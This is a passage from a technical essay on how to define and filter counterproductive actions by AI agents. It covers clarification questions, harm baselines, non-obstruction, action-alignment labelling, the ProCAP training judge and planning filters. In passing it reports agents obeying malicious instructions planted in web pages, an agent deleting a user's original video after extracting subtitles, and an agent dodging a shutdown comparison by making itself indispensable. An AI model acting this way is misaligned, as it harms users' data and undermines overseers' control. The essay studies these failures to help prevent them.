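The proposed explanation is that an answer is worth at most its initial value times the share of work that doesn't depend on it. A goal shapes nearly everything an agent does, whereas an agent that doesn't know which file to use can often find out by looking around. Some of these groups were small, with as few as five combinations of task and model. There were also exceptions. For example, on the software tasks, agents told about a missing constraint 90% of the way through still succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 56% for agents that were never told.

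Gulati and colleagues then let three models decide when to ask, in 300 sessions of simulated office work. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. By those points, an answer about the goal has lost most of its value. The rates aren't fixed traits of the models, since Pu and colleagues recorded 87% for GPT-5.2, 79% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 32% for Gemini 3 Flash on tasks from the same office benchmark.

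Part of the variation comes from the harness, the software that manages a model's context and tools. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models in four harnesses, with 20,160 runs in all. When instructions were incomplete, agents asked questions in 26.6% of runs in one harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in the other three. Nobody answered the questions, so the researchers estimated how much answers would have helped by replacing the result of each run that included a question with the same system's average result on the complete task.

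| What was missing | Finished the task | Finished it within the rules | Estimate with answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 76.5% | – |
| The goal | 13.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| The context, such as which source to use | 21.0% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| A constraint, such as files not to open | 77.5% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

The estimates are probably too high, because they assume that one question recovers all the missing information. Even under that assumption, answers would hardly have helped with missing constraints. If the runs with questions were otherwise typical, the gain of 3.2 points implies that agents asked in only about 4% of these cases.

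Calculating the value of questions more accurately wouldn't help an agent discover a missing constraint. An agent can notice that a goal is missing, list the possibilities and work out what an answer is worth, but an instruction with a missing constraint looks complete. If every completion the kitchen robot considers treats the medicine in the fridge as irrelevant, then throwing it out has no regret under any of them, and the robot correctly calculates that asking about it is worth nothing.

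## When an action is counterproductive

If the robot throws out medicine that the principal needs, it has plainly made things worse. Counterproductive actions are harder to define in general, because each of these definitions gives a wrong or unclear answer in some ordinary case: the action takes the agent further from the goal, it has a negative advantage, it serves the goal worse than doing nothing would, it leads to a dead end, or nobody could justify it as part of a workflow toward the goal.

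### Further from the goal, or short of the best

Under the first definition, detours such as cleaning the fridge count as counterproductive if the agent measures distance roughly, for instance by counting unmet conditions. Even if the agent uses the exact cost-to-go, bad luck can make a good action count as counterproductive.

Suppose an agent needs a file that is in folder A with probability 0.7 and otherwise in folder B. Opening a folder, going back and opening the file each take one step. The agent tries A first and finds it empty. The file was two steps away, through B, and is now three steps away. Opening A was still the right move because, given what the agent knew, it lowered the expected number of remaining steps from 2.6 to 1.6.

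The second definition, negative advantage, averages over chance outcomes but depends on which policy is the baseline. Suppose a robot always breaks a jar when it empties the fridge. If its own policy is the baseline, breaking the jar has an advantage of zero, because the value of the state already includes the breakage. With this baseline, no action that the robot always takes in a given state can have a negative advantage.

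If the baseline is the best policy, every action short of the best counts as counterproductive. In the example with two tables, suppose the principal wants the dining table. Taking out the dishes saves a minute compared with waiting, but it has an advantage of −2 because carrying them to the dining room would save three. If waiting had been the best available move, the same advantage would have meant two minutes lost. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) objects to much of the theory of misaligned AI because results that compare an agent only with the optimum can't distinguish an imperfect but useful agent from a harmful one.

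### Worse than doing nothing

The third definition puts the line where most people would, between helping and making things worse. Write ∅ for doing nothing. An action is then counterproductive if

Q(s,a) < Q(s,∅).

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the difference between these two values to penalise an agent for harmful side effects. Marklund and colleagues apply the same idea to an agent's whole deployment. Their baseline is the expected return if nobody deploys the agent, and any performance below it is detrimental. This baseline includes what people would have done themselves. If a housemate would have scrubbed the stove properly by evening, a robot that scrubs it badly before then can fall below the baseline, even though the stove is cleaner than it was.

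"Doing nothing" can mean at least three things.

| Baseline | What the robot's results are compared with | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The kitchen as the robot found it | Other people's messes count against the robot |
| Inaction from the start | The kitchen if the robot had never acted | Earlier good work can hide later harm |
| Stepwise inaction | The kitchen if the robot stops acting now | Almost anything passes when stopping would be a disaster |

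*Low impact agency* (2023) defines the first two baselines formally. The first is the starting state, s₀, and the second is the state that would follow from s₀ if the agent did nothing for t steps. Using the starting state requires no calculation, but *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) points out that everything that changes by itself then counts as a side effect.

The second baseline is the state the kitchen would be in if the robot had never acted. A robot that has cleaned the kitchen can break a mug and still leave it better than this baseline. After one bad mistake, even a useful action can leave the kitchen worse than the baseline. Some designers penalise every difference from this baseline, good or bad, which gives the robot a reason to undo its own work, for example by dirtying the fridge it has just cleaned.

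The stepwise version avoids both problems because it evaluates each action from the state in which the agent takes it. *Considerate Self-imagination* prefers it because doing nothing never incurs a penalty and the agent isn't penalized again for the same action at every later step.

### When waiting is itself harmful

A driver who does nothing on a highway will probably crash. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) uses this example to argue that inaction is a poor baseline for any task that needs continuous control. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) points out that on a winding road, the default outcome is always a crash, so the agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

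Suppose a pan of oil in the kitchen is about to catch fire. The robot could slide the pan off the heat, or it could sweep everything on the stove onto the floor. Either action is better than a fire, so neither is counterproductive by the third definition, even though the second needlessly breaks several plates.

The usual remedy is to choose a better default:

- *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) suggests a past state that people consider desirable.
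- *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers* considers a policy that experts know to be safe, but notes that designing one takes time and isn't always feasible.
- Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, let the default be any chosen action or policy, such as a placebo or standard clinical practice.
- *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses the least committing action that still serves the same intent. If an agent means to email a hundred customers, for instance, the default might be to save a draft. A contract fixes the default in advance, so that the operator can't pick a convenient one afterwards.

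People can still disagree about the right default. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, describe an autonomous car that detects a stationary car ahead. It would crash in 8 seconds, but the driver, Bob, would need 10 seconds to take over. The car steers into the safety fence and injures him. Doing nothing would have injured him much more severely, but Bob says that if the car had alerted him, he would have swerved and escaped unhurt.

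Beckers and colleagues treat this as a dispute about the default. They define an event as harmful to someone if it causes an outcome with utility below the default. They see it as an advantage that the definition leaves room for disagreement about the default, since that is often what people are really arguing about.

The definition also covers harm that would have happened anyway. Suppose the robot throws out the principal's lunch an hour before a housemate would have done the same. The principal is no worse off than if the robot had waited, but the robot still caused the loss. The action is harmful under this definition when the default is that the principal has her lunch.

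### How much worse, and how often

An action can beat the default on average and still do harm in some cases. Richens and colleagues imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. The second cures 80% and kills 20%. Both give a survival rate of 80%, but only the second kills people who would have lived without it. To capture the difference, they define the harm of an action a, compared with a default d, as

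harm = the expected value of max(0, U(d) − U(a)),

where U(a) is the utility the person actually gets and U(d) is what the same person would have got under the default. Benefit is the same with the two terms swapped, and the expected gain from acting is benefit minus harm. If surviving is worth 1, the first treatment has a benefit of 0.3 and a harm of 0. The second has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1. An agent that weighs harm more heavily than benefit will choose the first treatment. It needs a causal model to do so, because survival rates alone don't show who would have lived anyway.

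Marklund and colleagues address severity instead. A robot that knocks over a vase performs below the baseline, but that is hardly a catastrophe. They measure the drop against a second reference point, the orthogonal value, which is the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. In a kitchen, this might mean contents arranged at random. Performance V is catastrophic to degree η, a number between 0 and 1, if

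V ≤ baseline value − η × (baseline value − orthogonal value).

In Marklund and colleagues' grid example, the baseline value is about 7.8. About 4.1 of this comes from the good state people have already reached, and 3.7 from the improvements they would go on to make. The orthogonal value is 0, so a performance of 3.9 is catastrophic to degree 0.5. The measure makes sense only if the baseline value is higher than the orthogonal value. Marklund and colleagues mention a contrived case in which people start near the worst state and keep making things worse. The baseline value is then negative, and an agent could do badly and still beat it.

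### Dead ends

The fourth definition needs no baseline, only a test of whether the agent can still reach the goal. It counts breaking the jar as counterproductive, but not any mistake the agent can repair, however much work or money the repair takes. Parmar's kitchen has no dead ends, so a robot there could clean an already clean fridge a hundred times without any of those actions counting as counterproductive. Booking the wrong flight wouldn't count either if the agent could exchange it for a large fee.

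The definition is harder to apply when an action's outcome depends on chance, as with the steam cleaner that sometimes ruined the counters. Someone has to decide how much risk of a dead end is acceptable given what the agent stands to gain.

### When the goal is uncertain

When the objective has several possible completions, the robot can compare an action with waiting under each one and then combine the results. The action may be worse than waiting under all completions, worse in expectation, or worse under at least one. Each of these conditions implies the next.

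Carrying the dishes to the dining room is worse than waiting only if the principal wants the kitchen table. In expectation, it is worse than waiting if the probability that the principal wants the dining table is below ½. At a probability of 0.6, the trip is helpful but not the best choice. It leaves 9.4 minutes on average, which is less than waiting leaves but more than the 9 minutes left after taking out the dishes.

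If an action is worse under every completion, the robot can reject it without asking, because no answer from the principal could justify it. If it is worse under only some, asking the principal may be worthwhile. The strictest of the three versions, which rules out any action that causes a loss under any completion, is the no-worse rule that left the robot standing still in front of the dirty fridge. The most lenient version would let the robot throw out the medicine, because the principal doesn't care about it under at least one completion.

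### Non-obstruction

Alex Turner proposed a similar test in 2020 for the decision to switch on an AI system. Let S be a set of goals that a person might have. The system is non-obstructive with respect to S if switching it on doesn't lower what she can achieve for any goal in the set:

V(P, pol(P) | on) ≥ V(P, pol(P) | off), for every P in S.

Here pol(P) is the way the person would act if P were her goal, and V is the expected payoff for P when she acts that way. Unlike the no-worse rule, this condition lets her respond to what the system does.

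Suppose the principal needs 15 minutes to set either table by herself. If the robot is on, it carries the dishes to the dining room before she gets home and then follows her instructions, so setting the table takes another 7 or 13 minutes, depending on which one she wants. Both times are shorter than 15 minutes, so the robot obstructs neither goal, although moving the dishes fails the no-worse rule. A robot that set the dining table and refused to change it would obstruct the other goal. The first robot avoids this without knowing in advance which table she wants, because she tells it when she gets home.

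One objection is that specifying pol requires someone to model how the person would pursue every goal in S, including goals she doesn't have. If the model makes her too competent, the system can satisfy the condition while leaving her worse off. A robot might pack the dishes into unlabelled boxes and pass because in the model she opens the right box first. A defender can reply that the condition is meant to help people think about what they want from an AI, and that no system has to compute it. That is fair, but it means the condition can't serve directly as an action filter.

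*Human Control* (2023) restates the non-obstruction condition for the case where a person can ask an agent to shut down. It pairs each change in her goals with a change in her behaviour, and compares the agent's results with those of shutting down. It proves that an agent is non-obstructive in this sense exactly when it always obeys a request to shut down and keeps her vigilant, so that she makes the request when she should. The result covers only changes in her goals that don't make her less vigilant.

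A designer can therefore aim for two properties instead of modelling every goal, but whether she is vigilant enough still depends on what she actually wants. The comparison with shutdown also has a loophole, because an agent can pass it by making itself indispensable. For example, a robot that starts by taking the sink apart makes shutting it down worse than letting it finish.

Another objection is that a rule against any loss works badly when the default already serves one goal very well. Suppose a person could achieve payoffs of 100, 40 and 40 for three possible goals without any AI. One system would change these to 99, 90 and 90, and another to 100, 41 and 40. Only the second is non-obstructive, although the first is far more useful to someone who isn't sure which goal is hers. The rule can even forbid a system from warning her that she may be pursuing the wrong goal, because the warning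 may make her more cautious and slightly less successful at the first one.

One fix is to allow a small margin, so that she must still be able to achieve, say, 98% of what she could have achieved for each goal. The first system then passes, but it isn't clear how to choose the margin in general. The baseline is also still a problem, because a robot that wrecks the kitchen counts as obstructing nothing if another machine would have wrecked it anyway. To avoid this, one could define "off" as what the person could achieve by her own efforts within a limited time, such as a month.

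### Part of a legitimate workflow

The fifth definition asks whether someone could justify the action. Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *When Actions Go Off-Task*, apply it to agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. They call an action aligned if it meets three conditions:

1. The agent takes it to serve the user's instruction, and not some other directive, such as malicious text on a web page.
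2. It has no unauthorised or undesired consequences.
3. One can reasonably interpret it as contributing to the task, directly or indirectly.

An aligned action can be inefficient, exploratory or unsuccessful, as long as it is a genuine attempt to advance the user's goal.

One of the paper's examples shows why the second condition is necessary. A user wants the subtitles of a video saved as a separate file. The agent extracts them, checks the result and then deletes the original video to tidy up. The agent has done everything the user asked for, so a measure of distance to the stated goal would show nothing wrong.

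Three annotators applied the definition to 2,264 actions from 558 runs and labelled 1,000 of them misaligned. Of these, 562 followed malicious instructions, 210 did unintended harm and 228 were irrelevant to the task. The annotators agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.84, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Their guidelines helped by counting navigation, setup, checks and recovery from errors as normal work and making "aligned" the default in doubtful cases. The researchers had also inserted many of the unintended mistakes into otherwise normal runs, and these may be easier to recognise than natural ones.

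Whether an action meets the definition still depends on how the judge understands the task. In one run, the user wanted a code repository copied to the home folder, and the agent closed the file manager. An automated judge called this "unnecessary and counterproductive" because the window might have been useful later. The annotators called it aligned because the task required a terminal and closing an unneeded window is ordinary tidying. The second condition has a similar weakness, because a judge who doesn't know that the user wants to keep the video can't tell that deleting it is undesired.

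### Regression in ProCAP

Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ProCAP*, needed a definition that a language model could apply to every turn of an agent's training runs. Their judge sees the task, up to five earlier turns, and the current turn with its result. It labels a turn a regression in either of two cases:

- The agent loses a verified result or resource and has to redo more than a local repair.
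- The agent continues with something that has already failed or stalled, without a substantive change or useful new information.

Under the judge's instructions, a controlled, reversible change made for an established purpose doesn't count as a loss, so cleaning the fridge wouldn't be a regression even though it dirties a clean floor. A first failure that reveals an unknown cause counts as progress. Finding an empty folder counts as neither progress nor a regression.

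The judge also labels adaptation, which is whether the agent uses what it has already learned, and compliance, which is whether it keeps to the task's requirements and limits.

| Label | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress (p) | +0.5 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Adaptation (a) | +0.3 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Compliance (c) | 1 | −0.2 | −0.9 |

The credit for a turn is the smaller of c and

max(p, a, 0) + min(p, a, 0).

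Compliance therefore caps the credit but never adds to it. If the principal has told the robot to keep the medicine and the robot throws it out while clearing the fridge, the credit is −0.9, however much progress the robot made. Progress and adaptation can partly offset each other. In one of Zhong and colleagues' examples, an agent has to remove a song from every playlist. It removes the song from one playlist but overlooks another that it has already seen, so it earns 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1.

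Separate checks limit the credit to −0.1 if the program reports an error and to −0.5 if the agent exactly repeats a failed turn. This can penalise useful exploration. In one run, a crash revealed a bug in the agent's code, and the turn still received −0.1.

Training then subtracts the average credit over eight attempts at the same task. A turn with a small positive credit can end up negative if that average is higher, so this definition also uses a baseline.

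Zhong and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen3.5 and compared ProCAP with three other methods. GRPO, a common training method, gives every turn in a run the same credit, based on the final result. G2PO compares states that several runs share. TRIAGE has a judge assign each turn a single role, such as regression. The table shows average scores over three benchmarks of long computer tasks.

| Method | 4 billion parameters | 9 billion parameters |
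|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.9 | 44.2 |
| GRPO | 46.3 | 55.2 |
| G2PO | 40.5 | 53.7 |
| TRIAGE | 44.5 | 59.7 |
| ProCAP | 50.4 | 65.1 |

ProCAP's largest gains over GRPO were on AppWorld scenarios, which are groups of related tasks that count only if the agent completes every one. The smaller model scored 37.9% with ProCAP and 29.7% with GRPO, and the larger model scored 59.0% and 42.6%. On PinchBench, which was not used in training, the smaller model scored 55.0 with ProCAP and 50.2 with GRPO, and the larger model scored 61.7 and 54.2. On AppWorld's normal tasks, the smaller model did slightly worse with ProCAP (65.5%) than with GRPO (68.5%).

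These comparisons test the whole scheme, so they don't show how much the regression label contributed. The judge also agreed with reference labels on only 74.2% of 400 turns, and those labels came from another AI system. The results suggest that a rough definition can be good enough for training, where errors partly average out over many turns. It may not be good enough for an agent about to delete a file, which has only one chance to get the decision right.

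### Five cases

The table applies the definitions to single actions. It leaves out non-obstruction, which concerns the decision to switch on a whole system. The cases are as follows:

- **Fridge:** The robot cleans the fridge, the only dirty thing in the kitchen. The principal probably meant to include it, but may not have.
- **Login:** A web agent with a password leaves the comment page to log in.
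- **Backup:** An agent has finished updating a spreadsheet and deletes the backup. The user may want to keep it or may not care.
- **Folder:** An agent looks in the likelier of two folders and finds it empty.
- **Vinegar:** The robot has poured bleach into the sink to remove stains and now adds vinegar to remove limescale. Each is harmless alone, but together they give off chlorine gas.

| Is it counterproductive? | Fridge | Login | Backup | Folder | Vinegar |
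|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further from the goal | Only by a rough measure | Only by a rough measure | If she wants it | Yes | Yes |
| Negative advantage, own habits as baseline | No | No | No | No | No |
| Negative advantage, best policy as baseline | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Worse than waiting | No | No | If she wants it | No | Yes |
| Dead end | No | No | If she wants it | No | If it injures someone |
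| Worse under some completion | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Worse in expectation | If p is below 0.8 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Worse under all completions | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Fails Ning and colleagues' conditions | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regression in ProCAP | No | No | Probably | No | Probably not |

In the first five rows, we assume that she wants the fridge clean. In the second row, we also assume that the agent always acts this way, and in the third, that the best policy lacks information about which folder holds the file.

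For the fridge, p is the probability that she meant to include it. Cleaning it saves one step if she did and adds four if she didn't, so the threshold is 0.8. Comparing whole plans could favour cleaning it at a much lower probability, because the task fails if the robot never cleans a fridge that she wanted clean.

Even if the user doesn't want the backup, deleting it has a negative advantage under the best policy, but only because the agent wastes a step. An idle click has a negative advantage for the same reason. Comparing completions of the objective gives a better reason to call the deletion counterproductive, because it gains nothing under either completion and loses something under the one where the user wants the backup.

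Whether a judge catches the harm in pouring the vinegar depends on how much of the history it is given. Pouring the bleach was fine at the time, and pouring the vinegar would have been fine too if the robot had rinsed the sink first. A definition that uses the full state identifies the second step as the harmful one, whichever liquid comes first. A judge given only recent turns may miss it. If the robot poured the bleach six turns ago, the input to ProCAP's judge includes the vinegar but not the bleach, unless a later turn mentions it. Even when the input includes both, the gas fits the compliance label better than regression. Ning and colleagues give their detector a running summary of the whole history, but they list harm that builds up over many low-risk steps as an unsolved problem.

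## Filtering actions by plans and by search

ProCAP's judge scores a step after the agent has taken it. An action filter instead removes options before the agent chooses, or blocks the chosen action before the agent carries it out. This saves effort and can prevent harm, but the agent cannot consider options the filter has removed, so the filter's mistakes are hard to correct.

A filter is solution-preserving if it leaves at least one way to reach the goal whenever one exists. It is sound if it removes only actions that should be removed. A filter can have one property without the other. For example, a filter that allowed only the plan "fridge, stove, counters, floor, garbage, sink" would be solution-preserving in the kitchen but not sound, because it would stop the robot from mopping the floor before wiping the counters, which works just as well.

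If a filter should remove only actions that lead to dead ends, a sound filter always leaves a path to the goal, because no step on such a path leads to a dead end. But a sound filter may leave no path to the goal if it should also remove harmful actions. For example, if the only way to clean the fridge would ruin the medicine, a good filter stops the robot from cleaning the fridge. A filter that removes nothing is sound and preserves solutions, so a designer also has to consider how much a filter removes.

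### A rule that works only in messy kitchens

A simple filter for the kitchen robot would reject any action that raises the number of unmet conditions. As an earlier section showed, a robot that follows this rule never cleans the fridge when nothing else is dirty. The rule is neither sound nor solution-preserving, because it removes the only good first move and leaves no way to reach the goal.

The rule leaves the robot stuck in this way from 12 of the kitchen's 64 states, all with a dirty fridge and little other mess. If the counters are also dirty and the garbage is full, cleaning the fridge dirties the floor but spoils nothing else, so the number of unmet conditions stays at three and the rule allows the action. The robot can therefore clean a messy kitchen but not a nearly clean one, and a designer who tested it only on messy kitchens might never find the fault.

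Parmar's measure of progress avoids this problem. If the filter allows only actions that strictly enlarge the set of secure objects, at least one action passes in every state short of the goal. In this kitchen, the filter removes exactly the moves that waste a step. *Learning Measures of Progress for Planning Domains* describes an algorithm that tries to learn measures with this guarantee from example solutions, so that nobody has to design them by hand, but the guarantee still requires an exact goal.

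### Plans as filters

An agent without an exact goal can still compare its options with what it has already decided. The philosopher Michael Bratman (1992), in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, argues that this is one of the main uses of intentions about the future. People have little time to think when they have to act, and they need to coordinate with others and with their own later actions. Settling some questions in advance helps with both.

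Plans are usually partial. Someone may decide to buy a book without deciding how to get to the shop or how to pay. A partial plan leaves the person to work out the means, and it also limits which means are acceptable. In Bratman's example, he intends to fly home on Sunday evening and has to get from his hotel to the airport. The afternoon limousine would get him there, but he has also planned to meet an old friend that afternoon, so he can ignore the limousine and compare only taking a cab or a bus after the meeting. Bratman calls this role of plans a "filter of admissibility" on options.

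*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) turned the idea into a design for artificial agents, later known as IRMA. One component generates options for filling in the agent's partial plans, and another generates options when the agent notices a change in its surroundings. A compatibility filter checks every option against the existing plans. The agent then compares the options that pass and adds its choice to its plans.

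The filter is worthwhile only if checking an option takes less work than weighing it. Bratman and colleagues suggest, for example, checking only whether an option overlaps in time or place with something the agent already intends to do. A check this simple will sometimes be wrong. They call a filter "leaky" if it lets incompatible options through and "clogged" if it blocks compatible ones. A leaky filter usually leads only to some extra thinking, because the agent can still reject the option later, but a clogged filter can make the agent miss its best option.

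The filter removes more options when the agent's plans are more detailed. Bratman and colleagues point out that a plan to spend all one's cash on lunch conflicts with a plan to buy a book with cash, but not with a plan simply to buy a book.

### When should a plan give way?

If an agent's plans filtered out every incompatible option, the agent could never respond to a surprise. Bratman and colleagues therefore add an override that runs alongside the compatibility filter and checks for signs that an incompatible option deserves attention. When it finds such signs, the agent weighs the option against the intention it conflicts with, and may still keep the intention.

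They illustrate the possible results with Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie sets out to fix a faulty display by replacing its picture tube, and brings a new tube.

| What Rosie finds | Does it reconsider? | What reconsidering leads to, or would have led to | Was that right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contrast is turned off | Yes | A much cheaper repair | Yes |
| The old tube is repairable | Yes | A slightly better repair, not worth the time spent deciding | No |
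| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Yes | The original plan | No |
| A spare tube, worse than the one it brought | No | The original plan | Yes |
| A spare tube, slightly better and easy to compare | No | A small gain for little effort | No |
| A spare tube, slightly better, but comparing would hold up important work | No | A small gain that costs too much | Yes |

In the last case, Rosie uses the worse tube and would have switched if it had stopped to think. Rosie was still right not to stop, because it needed the time for other work.

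Tuning the override to avoid one kind of mistake makes the other kind more likely. If tubes are expensive, Rosie should reconsider whenever there might be a way to avoid using one, even though this will sometimes waste time. If all tubes are much alike, Rosie should ignore spares, even though this will sometimes mean missing a better one. Bratman and colleagues argue that no design can avoid both mistakes entirely. If an override fired only when reconsidering would lead to a worthwhile change, deliberation would be pointless, since the agent could take the new option every time the override fired.

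Donald Davidson, another philosopher, had compared an intention to "an interim report", which no longer binds the agent once the facts turn out differently. Bratman agrees that some discoveries oblige an agent to reconsider, above all the discovery that it can't do what it intended. For lesser surprises, such as theatre tickets that cost more than expected, he thinks people mostly rely on habit, because deciding each time whether to reconsider would take too much thought. He would judge such a habit by its long-term results, so keeping to a plan can be reasonable even when changing it would have been better.

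The designer still has to decide which signs should trigger the override. Cariani (2024), in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, reviews earlier answers, most of them tested in Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent earns points by pushing tiles into holes that appear and disappear. Under one rule, the agent reconsiders when a new hole is worth sufficiently more points than its current target. This rule is specific to Tileworld, and it fails even there when the agent needs only a few more points and should take the nearest hole. Under another rule, the agent reconsiders at fixed intervals. In simulations, agents that never reconsidered before finishing did better when the world changed slowly, and agents that reconsidered constantly did best when it changed very fast. But a timer ignores what has changed. A third possible rule compares how desirable the two options are overall,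 which would work for any task but takes about as much computation as the deliberation it is supposed to save.

Cariani proposes comparing individual factors that contribute to an option's desirability and that the agent can read off at almost no cost, such as a hole's points or its distance. He calls them known determinants. The override fires if, for at least one determinant d,

d(new option) − d(current choice) > τ,

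where τ is a threshold set separately for each determinant. The agent compares only options that answer the same question, such as which hole to fill next.

Suppose the current target is worth 4 points and is 10 steps away, and the thresholds are 4 points and 5 steps. A hole worth 9 points triggers the override even if it is 60 steps away, and the agent will probably reject it after deliberating. A hole worth 7 points and 6 steps away is both more valuable and closer, but neither difference reaches its threshold, so the agent never considers it. A designer could add points per step as another determinant, and Cariani suggests a similar remedy for agents with a target score. But each added determinant makes the override more like full deliberation. Cariani hasn't tested the proposal in simulations but says that someone should.

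### What a plan-based filter can't catch

A compatibility filter checks whether an option is consistent with what the agent has already decided, not whether it brings the goal closer. That makes it useful when the objective is only partly specified. Suppose the robot has decided to put the jars on the counters while it cleans the fridge. It can rule out drying dishes on the counters without knowing which table the principal wants set or how much she cares about the fridge.

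The filter also inherits any mistake in the plan. If the principal didn't want the fridge cleaned, the filter allows every step of cleaning it and rejects leaving it alone. If the robot plans to empty the fridge into the bin, throwing out the medicine fits the plan, so the filter rejects keeping it. An override based on known determinants won't help unless one of them concerns the medicine.

For the same reason, a plan-based filter preserves solutions only if at least one way of reaching the goal includes the plan. Suppose the robot has decided to keep the counters clean all evening, but every way of cleaning the fridge dirties them. The filter then removes every way of cleaning the fridge, and only the override can restore one.

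In *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman (2017) asks why an agent should keep its plans consistent in a case where doing so brings no benefit. He argues that the general usefulness of planning is only part of the answer, and also appeals to what it takes for an agent to govern itself. Usefulness seems reason enough for a designer to build the filter, but a filter justified this way deserves no more trust than the plan behind it.

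### Helpful actions

Planning programs filter actions for a different reason. They search through possible sequences of actions, and the number of sequences grows very quickly. There are a million sequences of three actions if every state has 100 actions, but only eight if every state has two.

The planner FF filters actions with the same relaxed plan it uses to estimate distance. Hoffmann and Nebel give the example of a robot in room A that holds two balls and must deliver them to room B. It can move to room B or drop either ball. The relaxed plan is to move and then drop both balls, so moving is the only action that looks useful now.

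FF counts an action as helpful if it is available now and makes true at least one fact that the relaxed plan needs by the end of its first step. Keeping only the relaxed plan's own first actions would be too strict. Suppose a robot arm is holding block C, and the goal is to put A on B. The relaxed plan has to free the arm first, but because it ignores side effects, it may do so by putting C on top of A or B, where C gets in the way. Putting C on the table also frees the arm, so FF counts that action as helpful too.

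In the kitchen with the dirty fridge, the relaxed plan is to clean the fridge, so FF's filter keeps the action that the counting rule removes.

Hoffmann and Nebel measured the effect on 939 tasks from 20 domains, with a limit of 150 seconds per task. When the planner used FF's distance estimate and search method, considering only helpful actions made it significantly faster in 15 domains and slower in 2. The table shows average times in seconds, with unsolved tasks counted as 150.

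| Domain | All actions | Helpful actions only |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule (processing objects on machines) | 141.4 | 13.8 |
| Logistics (delivering parcels) | 111.5 | 11.9 |
| Fridge (replacing broken compressors) | 52.6 | 2.8 |
| Briefcaseworld (moving objects in a briefcase) | 116.2 | 150.0 |
| Bulldozer | 15.7 | 141.0 |

In Schedule, a state can have hundreds of successors, and the filter keeps about 2% of them. The filter rarely made plans longer, which suggests that it usually keeps the actions on short routes to the goal.

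In Briefcaseworld, filtering by relaxed plans removes an action that the real plan needs. Moving the briefcase moves everything inside it, but a relaxed plan ignores that the objects have left their old location. It therefore never includes taking an object out of the briefcase, so the filter removes that action.

### Losing every solution

Hoffmann and Nebel also construct a small abstract task in which the filter discards all the solutions. A household version might have a robot, a clean floor and a dirty window, with the goal of having both clean. The robot can hose the window, which muddies the floor, or fetch a cloth and wipe the window, which takes two steps but leaves the floor clean. It can also hose the floor, which splashes mud on the window, or fetch a mop and use that.

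The relaxed plan ignores the mud and uses the quicker method, so only the two hosing actions count as helpful. After hosing the window, the robot has a dirty floor, and again only hosing counts as helpful. It can alternate between the two hosing actions forever, although fetching the cloth would have solved the problem in two steps. The filter alone causes this failure, since the task has no dead ends.

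One version of the filter avoids this by combining all the relaxed plans the planner could find, including longer ones, and always keeps the first action of every shortest solution. But in all the test domains that Hoffmann and Nebel wrote in the basic planning language, it kept every available action.

FF has a second filter, called added goal deletion. When the planner has just achieved a goal, it checks whether the relaxed plan for the remaining goals would undo it. If so, the planner abandons that state because it probably achieved the goal too early. In the kitchen, this correctly stops the robot from washing the sink while the floor is still dirty. But if the kettle starts out empty and the robot has to make tea and leave the kettle full, it must fill the kettle, make the tea and fill the kettle again. The filter rejects the first filling because making tea will empty the kettle, even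 though there is no other way to start.

FF can use such filters because it applies them only in a first, quick attempt. If that fails, FF discards everything and starts again with a complete search that considers all actions. When the first attempt fails, it usually fails fast, so little time is lost, although the complete search can run out of memory on large problems. Starting again also works only if the actions haven't been carried out, since a new search can't clean a floor that a robot has already muddied.

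### Removing only dead ends

A planner can also filter by removing states from which the goal is out of reach. If even a relaxed plan doesn't exist, the distance estimate is infinite. Any real plan would also work as a relaxed plan, since ignoring an action's harmful side effects never makes the plan fail. An infinite estimate therefore proves that the state is a dead end. Hoffmann states the general condition for safe removal:

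if h(s) = ∞, then the true distance from s to the goal is also ∞,

where h is the estimate. A filter that meets this condition removes only dead ends, so it is both sound and solution-preserving.

Suppose the goal includes an unbroken jar and no action can repair one. Once the jar breaks, no relaxed plan exists and the planner recognises the dead end. But it can miss other dead ends, as it did with the trucks that had burned too much fuel. Hoffmann shows that in domains with unrecognised dead ends, these can form regions of any depth, and a search can spend a long time in them before it fails.

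No fast method is known for finding all dead ends. Hoffmann and Nebel prove that even deciding whether a task has any is PSPACE-complete, as hard as planning itself. A planner that checks for dead ends quickly and must never discard a solvable state therefore has to let some dead ends through.

### Learning from a dead end

A planner can at least avoid repeating a mistake. *PRP Rebooted* (Muise, McIlraith and Beck, 2023) presents PR2, a planner for tasks where an action can have several possible results. PR2 is given the possible results but not their probabilities, and it searches for a policy that always leaves some way to reach the goal. For example, scrubbing a stove is acceptable because a robot can try again if a scrub fails.

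Suppose the robot's gripper is wet and the jar may slip when the robot lifts it. PR2 handles the broken jar as follows:

1. It finds that the goal is out of reach from the state with the broken jar.
2. It drops facts from the description of that state for as long as the remaining ones still rule out a relaxed plan. The state of the sink, the stove and everything else turns out not to matter, which leaves only "the jar is broken". If the jar is a seventh yes-or-no fact in the kitchen, this one condition covers 64 states.
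3. It works backwards to find the actions that could produce this condition and when they could do so. Here it learns never to lift the jar with a wet gripper.
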